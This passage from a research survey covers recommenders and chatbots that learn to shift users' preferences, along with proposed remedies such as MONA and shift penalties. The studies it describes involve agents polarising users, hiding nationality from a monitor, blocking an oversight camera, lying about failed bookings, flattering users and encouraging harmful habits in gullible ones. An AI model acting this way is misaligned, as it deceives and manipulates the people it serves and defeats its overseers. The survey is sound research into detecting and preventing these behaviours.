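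Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how other learners learn. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The ranking uses only the reward at the last step of each interval. At that step, a learner that has cooperated throughout gets 0 and one that has defected throughout gets −0.5, so the cooperators survive. Selection therefore favors behavior that raises later reward, even though each learner is still myopic.

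Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals. They occurred even with selection after every step, probably because a learner that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated one step earlier and to be receiving the benefit. An outer process that instead maximised total reward over each interval also led to cooperation when the interval was longer than one step.

Q-learning, a standard value-based method, sometimes failed even without an outer process. In 10 of 30 runs, a myopic ε-greedy learner cooperated most of the time. When the agent switches to defecting, it gets 0.5 once and then −0.5 for as long as it continues, so its estimate of defecting's value soon falls again. Something similar happened to the ε-greedy learner in Newcomb's problem. The Q-learning result required an artificial bad memory of defecting and a first state that counted as cooperation. Without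 this setup, the learner always learned to defect.

### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer helps it survive selection. In the unit test, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Q-learning with swapping passed the test in every run.

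The remedy did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever a user sees an article at the top of the page, users of that type become slightly more interested in articles of that type. They also visit more often the more they like what they see. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 under population-based training, which copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. They ran 20 trials of this comparison.

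Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps a single type usually dominated. Some of this would happen with any recommender, because the researchers built the shifts into the simulation, so it is more informative to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those under population-based training had caused more change than the others, and at low accuracy they had caused less. This pattern held as long as the user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

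Swapping did little to reduce the shift here, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the news service start with the same users, but their tastes diverge, so a recommender moved to a new copy has to serve different tastes, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best move is the same in every copy.

A company could reveal the incentive without population-based training. If it runs several versions of a recommender for a month each and keeps the one with the most clicks at the end, it selects for versions that have made their users click more, even if every version was trained only on immediate clicks.

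### User tampering

Reinforcement learning allows many recommenders to plan for later clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) analyses these recommenders with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show how decisions, other variables and rewards affect one another. The recommender has only a record of clicks. Two students may have clicked on the same three articles about university politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appeared in the photos. They will respond differently to an article about national politics, so the diagram needs another variable for each user's actual interests.

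A recommendation can change the user's interests, which affect later clicks and therefore the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender can raise its reward this way. They say a recommender "exploits" tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations don't change interests.

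In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Recommending only left-wing articles to the strong left user yields an average of 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the limit, showing those first and then 22 left-wing articles would yield an average of 17.3 clicks, 0.8 from the first eight and 16.5 from the rest.

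A Q-learning agent discovered this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter finding out what they liked, mainly showed them right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then mostly showed left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarise centrists, whose tastes it couldn't change. It went through the same three phases with four types of user not seen in training.

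A much simpler recommender earned a similar reward. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training consistently leads to tampering even when a safer policy would do about as well. But the simple recommender also showed a left-wing user about three right-wing articles, so some of its reward came from the same effect. The simulation assumes that opposing articles polarise people, so it shows that an ordinary algorithm will exploit such an effect if it exists, but doesn't measure how large the effect is in reality.

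### Do real recommenders change people?

The longest-running evidence comes from experiments that alter real users' feeds. They mostly measure political views rather than tastes, and have found little or no effect.

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among users who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative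 direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches a feed off can therefore miss a change that happened earlier. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. Only a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and they may not respond like other people.

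*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested biased recommendations on nearly 9,000 people using an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the study does not rule out effects that build up over months.

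*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in which a browser extension gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one, on a 100-point scale, fell by about 1.5 points. That would offset two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States, but it is a small change for any one person. An earlier ten-day experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), found a reduction of 2.1 points. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge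 of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, so a change by the platforms could have a larger effect.

There is also evidence that recommenders can make a temporary change in users' behaviour last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign and changed what it showed them, so they remained more engaged after the campaign ended, which its organisers had not intended.

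None of these experiments shows that a recommender changes people because the change raises its score. X's algorithm increased engagement and shifted opinions, but engagement may have risen because the posts were more interesting. To establish tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, researchers would have to retrain the recommender on users it cannot influence, which is possible only in a simulation.

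### Ignoring the reward that comes from changing users

Adding a penalty for changing users would require deciding which changes are bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose to remove the incentive instead. They divide the state into a "delicate" part $z$, such as a user's preferences, and the rest, $s$. A part of the state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then chooses each action as follows:

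1. Pick a default course of action, such as random recommendations.
2. Estimate how the delicate part would develop under the default. Call this course $\bar z_1, \bar z_2, \dots$
3. For each possible action, simulate the rest of the state as usual, but keep the delicate part on its default course.
4. Take the action with the highest simulated return, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, \bar z_t)\big]$.
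5. Observe what really happened, including any change in $z$, and start again.

If simulating the default is too difficult, the designer can assume a simple rule for how $z$ changes, or hold it at its current value. Either way, the simulated preferences don't depend on the action, so the agent calculates no gain from changing the user's preferences.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1, because the ice cream has melted by then. A short path earns 10, but someone is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. If the person's position is delicate, the agent's simulation leaves the person on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing appears useless and the agent takes the long path. The agent has no reason to change the person's position, but it doesn't try to preserve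 it either. If the person falls in by accident, the agent observes this and takes the short path.

In the example, the safer behaviour reduces the measured reward by nine-tenths. The drawbacks were much smaller in the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the selection step in population-based training, scoring each recommender as if its users' preferences had stayed the same or had followed a default course. Over 100 runs, preferences drifted less than under ordinary selection, while accuracy was about the same and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty changed as much as under ordinary selection, which the researchers intended because they consider it legitimate to win loyalty through good service. Context swapping reduced the drift at first but increased it by the end, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

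Preferences still drifted. Users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their preferences, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the side effects of its ordinary behaviour are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and acknowledge that it is hard to prove.

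The method also needs a good causal model. Experiments generally cannot establish how the delicate part would have changed over several steps, so the designer has to rely on a simulator or further assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a related problem with rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of the user's preferences. If the user becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, a recommender with an outdated model will keep showing too little political content. Observing the user again before each decision helps, but only if the system can measure interests, not just clicks.

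### Looking one step ahead, with an overseer

A later proposal by several Google DeepMind researchers, again led by Sebastian Farquhar, doesn't require the designer to say which parts of the world are delicate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a myopic learner with an overseer who judges the long-term value of each action. An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. A MONA agent instead learns to choose

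$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Training takes three steps:

1. The agent acts and receives the immediate reward.
2. The overseer rates the action without seeing what it led to.
3. The update credits the action with these two numbers and nothing that happens afterwards.

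The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer considers each step useful. A MONA agent provably has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer about the current action. With perfect approval, MONA finds the optimal policy. If the approval comes from the value of an expert's policy, the agent gets at least as much reward as the expert.

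A recommender trained this way would earn a click plus a rating of the recommendation's long-term value. Showing right-wing articles to a left-wing user in order to get more clicks later would pay only if the overseer approved of those articles. The researchers didn't test a recommender, but they tried MONA on three tasks that reward similar multi-step strategies:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.
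- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, and then decided on them using only the summary. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality through a more positive or negative tone, which the monitor missed. The MONA agent did not, and scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.
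- An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the episode. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the published data that ordinary training led the agent to block the camera and push in a second box 91.5% of the time. With MONA it never did so, and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

These are small problems, and the two with language models have only two steps. MONA can't prevent harmful actions that are rewarded immediately, such as flattering a user or choosing a sensational headline. It also requires the learner to stay myopic. If a company trained several MONA recommenders and kept the one with the most clicks after a month, this selection could restore the incentive to change users, as population-based training did in the unit test.

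The main drawback of MONA is that the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore intend the method for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose failures they expected developers to notice and correct.

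The safety benefit also depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. A recommender whose "long-term value" was an estimate based on users' later clicks would have the same problem.

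Approval that does not depend on outcomes has to come from people or from a model of their judgement, which may be inaccurate. Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera task with a learned estimate. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed to complete the task. That run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiments, so more training might improve the result or might bring back the camera-blocking.

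## When the agent can change what people want

A recommender that polarises its users to get more clicks is maximising the wrong thing, since clicks are only a proxy for what people want. But even a system that optimises directly for what people want has a problem if it can change their wants, because its actions then change the standard by which people judge it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, it is unclear which request it should respect. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may soothe her worries about her health until she enjoys unhealthy food without guilt. Alice would then be satisfied, but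 this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It keeps the states $S$ and actions $A$ of an ordinary MDP and adds three things:

- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about the person that affects how they rate the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
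- $P(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the transition model. It gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change both.
- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the rating that the person would give a step when in cognitive state $\theta$.

A person in one cognitive state can also rate what happens when they are in another. For example, a sober person can object in advance to anyone giving them the car keys when they are drunk.

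Over $H$ steps, the agent maximises a sum of ratings:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{?}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{?}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{?}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\big]$$

The designer has to decide which cognitive state replaces each question mark. If one policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach, the decision doesn't matter. If no such policy exists, the problem is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

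### A personal trainer under four rules

In one of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She rates the two actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

Energised Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Suppose she starts out tired and the trainer acts five times:

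| Rule | Never nudge | Always nudge | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by initial preferences | 50 | −500 | Never nudge |
| Judge by current preferences | 50 | 300 | Always nudge |
| Judge by final preferences | 50 | 500 | Always nudge |
| Don't influence her preferences | 50 | not allowed | Never nudge |

Under the second rule, tired Diana rates the first nudge at −100 and energised Diana rates the other four at 100 each. Under the third, energised Diana rates all five, so the total no longer includes tired Diana's objection to the first nudge.

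Under the first rule, the trainer's behaviour depends on when it learned her preferences. If it learned them while she was energised, it would always nudge her. If she then became tired for some other reason, it would nudge her back, against her current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Under the second rule, the best action depends on how far ahead the trainer plans. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but nudging earns more over three (100 against 30). The paper proves a general version for problems with two reward functions, a permanent change and no chance events. If the person's average rating could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an agent that maximises current ratings will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead.

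Planning over a shorter horizon removes some of these incentives, as it did for the recommenders in the previous section, but it can create others. Clickbait gets a high rating now but disillusions the reader later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it over ordinary news. A system that plans further ahead can account for that later disillusionment, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

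### The same numbers in a different story

In another example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see them all the time. The ratings and transitions are identical to Diana's, with "show conspiracies" in place of "nudge". Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, at least sometimes, but almost no one would want the system to convert Bob. Any rule that uses only the mathematical structure has to treat the two cases the same way.

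Converting Bob can be defended under the second rule on the grounds that, if the numbers are right, he ends up better off in total. This defence assumes that ratings from two different states of mind can be added as if they were on the same scale, and that nobody rates strategically. Tired Diana could prevent the nudges over five steps by rating the first one at −400 instead of −100. Energised Diana could then raise her own ratings to bring the nudges back, and neither would have a reason to stop.

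Making $\theta$ part of the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, but this doesn't help the designer choose a rule for scoring whole histories, because the rule has to be chosen first. Carroll and colleagues prove that the conversion is possible for any such rule, as long as the state records the history.

### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight rules:

| Rule | What the agent aims for | Main weakness |
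|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High ratings by the person's preferences at each step | Pays for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | High ratings by the preferences the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | High ratings by the preferences the person started with | Can lock these in, and can still lead to influence |
| Natural shifts reward | High ratings by the preferences the person would have had without the agent | Can't help people improve on that course, and can still lead to influence |
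| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering the natural course of preferences | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | A high current rating for the next step only | Allows clickbait, and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | High ratings by one chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every reachable set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

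"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, the condition in the last row. "Pareto" means that, in addition, any other policy that meets this condition and is better by one set of preferences must be worse by another.

Carroll and colleagues roughly match these rules to existing methods. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning maximise clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare finished answers, which is closer to final reward and creates an incentive for the model to win the rater over by flattery or hiding information. A developer who first learns a model of someone's preferences and then trains a chatbot on it over long conversations uses something like initial reward.

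An agent judged by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates each step at −10.

The two strictest rules avoid this, but they rarely select anything other than the default action, which is doing nothing or, in the clickbait example, showing ordinary news. Constrained real-time reward selects the default in all five examples that the paper tabulates, and ParetoUD does so in four. In the fifth, ParetoUD approves influence that many people would question. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always falls one short of his target. Under ParetoUD, the assistant makes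 him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. His original self would rate the result at 0, up from −1, but his anxious self rates it at −5. ParetoUD allows this because his anxious self would be even less happy with one unit.

Several of the rules also need a definition of inaction. A personal trainer can stay silent, but a recommender has to show something. Carroll and colleagues admit that treating ordinary news as the default is somewhat arbitrary.

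They conclude that all eight rules either invite unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no definitive notion of optimality when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and relatives whose preferences change without having a theory of how to do it. The argument doesn't prove that a ninth rule would fail. But if we agree that the trainer should nudge and the other system should not convert, the comparison between Diana and Bob shows that no formula can get both cases right from the ratings and transitions alone.

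### Changes a person would endorse

The agent also needs to know why the person changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates changes that come from learning from genuine changes in values. If Alice gives up fast food after reading what is in it, an assistant can aim for what she would want if she were well informed. But if she becomes a parent and starts to care less about her career, neither set of preferences is better informed, so the assistant can't use that standard to choose between them.

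*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related distinction between changes in people's moral judgements over time. An AI system should follow legitimate changes, such as a considered change of mind, and may ignore others. Giving some answers more weight may suit legitimate changes, while training methods that tolerate noise suit random variation. Either way, developers need to know what caused the change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole societies, whose values drift between generations or shift abruptly while an AI system's target stays fixed.

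Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object more directly to the search for a neutral rule. They argue that people form their preferences by interacting with tools, media and each other, so influence is normal and no AI system can avoid it. They also criticise ParetoUD because inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable. This criticism is a little unfair, since the Pareto condition rules out inaction whenever an unambiguously better option exists. But in most of the paper's examples no such option exists, so their complaint holds in practice.

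They propose to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how the system may change that person. They call these limits meta-preferences. One of them is inner coherence. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and let $D(\theta_t, s_t)$ measure how strongly the layers disagree about what to do at time $t$. A policy is acceptable only if

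$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of inner conflict that the designer tolerates. This could separate some cases that the DR-MDP treats alike. If Diana values fitness even when she is tired, doing nothing leaves her in conflict with herself and a nudge may resolve it.

A second limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not regret what happened when they look back from their final preferences. This has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist may look back with approval, and he may also be perfectly coherent. To exclude his case, Kanwal and Tran need their further limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or distort their beliefs. Setting those limits requires designers to judge which influence is legitimate, as Carroll and colleagues expected. The framework makes that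 judgement explicit, as constraints that people can debate, and Kanwal and Tran offer it as a starting point rather than a complete formal model.

### Penalising induced shifts

A designer can also avoid defining good changes and penalise unfamiliar ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this in four steps:

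1. Train a neural network on records of what a recommender offered and what users chose. The network learns to infer each user's preferences and to predict how they will change.
2. Use the network to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender, before anyone deploys it.
3. Compare the result with two "safe" courses. In one, users keep their initial preferences $u_0$. In the other, they develop the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ that they would have had with random recommendations.
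4. Train the new recommender to do well by all three standards, with equal weight:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat r_t(u_t) + \hat r_t(u_0) + \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_t(u)$ is the value, according to preferences $u$, of the item that the user picks at step $t$. If a recommender turns a football fan into a fan of cooking videos, those videos score well under the new preferences and badly under the old ones.

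The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. These are the totals over ten steps when the recommenders trained directly on those users:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
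| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users' tastes to one region, and the choices they ended up making had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The penalty kept users much closer to both safe courses. It also reduced engagement by 30%, a loss large enough to matter to a company, which put engagement below the level of the simple one-step recommender.

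In practice, a company would have to train and test the recommender on a learned model of its users. The penalty still worked when the researchers did this, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised version. But under the learned model, the unpenalised version scored 7.17, more than twice its true sum. As with other learned simulators, the model's errors inflated the score of a policy trained in it, although here the ranking was still correct.

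The simulation doesn't show how much real recommenders shift preferences, because the researchers designed it so that shifting them would be rewarded. Their method also needs a known formula for how users choose items based on their preferences, and random recommendations are only a rough substitute for having no recommender. Carroll and colleagues (2024) later listed this approach under natural shifts reward. The objection in the table applies to it, because a recommender that introduces someone to music they come to love is also penalized.

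### Chatbots that train on their users' approval

Companies can also train chatbots on ratings from their own users, who cost less than paid annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The model talked to other language models, which played the users and rated its replies. The researchers labelled conversations with especially high ratings thumbs up and those with especially low ratings thumbs down, trained the model on them, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

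They chose four settings in which users might approve of something harmful:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, which users couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
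- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

Only the advice setting closely resembles a DR-MDP, because the model's words there change what the user does, which affects the user's later ratings. Simulated users who tried the harmful thing had a good experience, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. In the therapy and political settings, the model exploits wishes that users already have. Conversations lasted only one or two replies, so an agent can learn this kind of behaviour without planning far ahead.

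Most real users would not approve of a therapist encouraging an addiction, so the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users had a background that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they approved of harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from the background text and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to do so even when the text didn't call the gameable users gullible.

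A model can learn to give harmful replies even if few users approve of them. Suppose 98 users out of 100 approve only of good advice and 2 approve only of harmful encouragement. A model that treats everyone alike does best by giving good advice, which gets 98 approvals, but a model that can tell the groups apart can get all 100 by encouraging the 2. The other 98 users don't discourage the harmful replies because they never see them.

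The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data. Filtering worked better. Before training, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, removed the conversations it judged harmful, which reduced harmful behaviour in several settings, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

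Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the tests showed no change, because they didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harm, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the remedy had worked. The model's written reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so it wasn't a reliable warning either.

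Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But every user in these experiments was simulated, partly because testing such chatbots on real people would raise ethical problems. The study shows that models trained this way will learn to identify gameable users if they exist and leave recognisable cues. It does not measure how many real users are like this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

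Ordinary users experienced a milder version of the problem in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that the company finished releasing on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the effect and began restoring the previous version the next day.

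The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. This early assessment covers several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

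OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had been both a reward in training and a reason for release, so the check before release shared the bias of the training reward.

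OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user tests look good. These changes address the second use of approval more than the first. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

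OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether the update changed what its users believed or wanted, and the faulty version was in full use for only a few days. The company lists emotional over-reliance among its concerns and says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Kanwal and Tran also point to users who depend emotionally on AI therapists and AI romantic partners. Such dependence is a reason for concern, but people can become dependent on a chatbot however its developers trained it. To isolate the effect of training a chatbot to win approval, researchers would have to compare users of two chatbots that differ only in whether they were trained that way.

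A longer trial that relied on the same ratings could make the problem harder to see. If users came to expect flattery, they would rate a flattering model more highly each month, and a company that judged by their latest ratings would conclude that the model was improving. The company could check this by asking users at the start what they want from the chatbot and judging later conversations by those answers, or by comparing users with people who never used the flattering version. These are the two baselines from the 2022 recommender paper, with a group of real people in place of the simulation.
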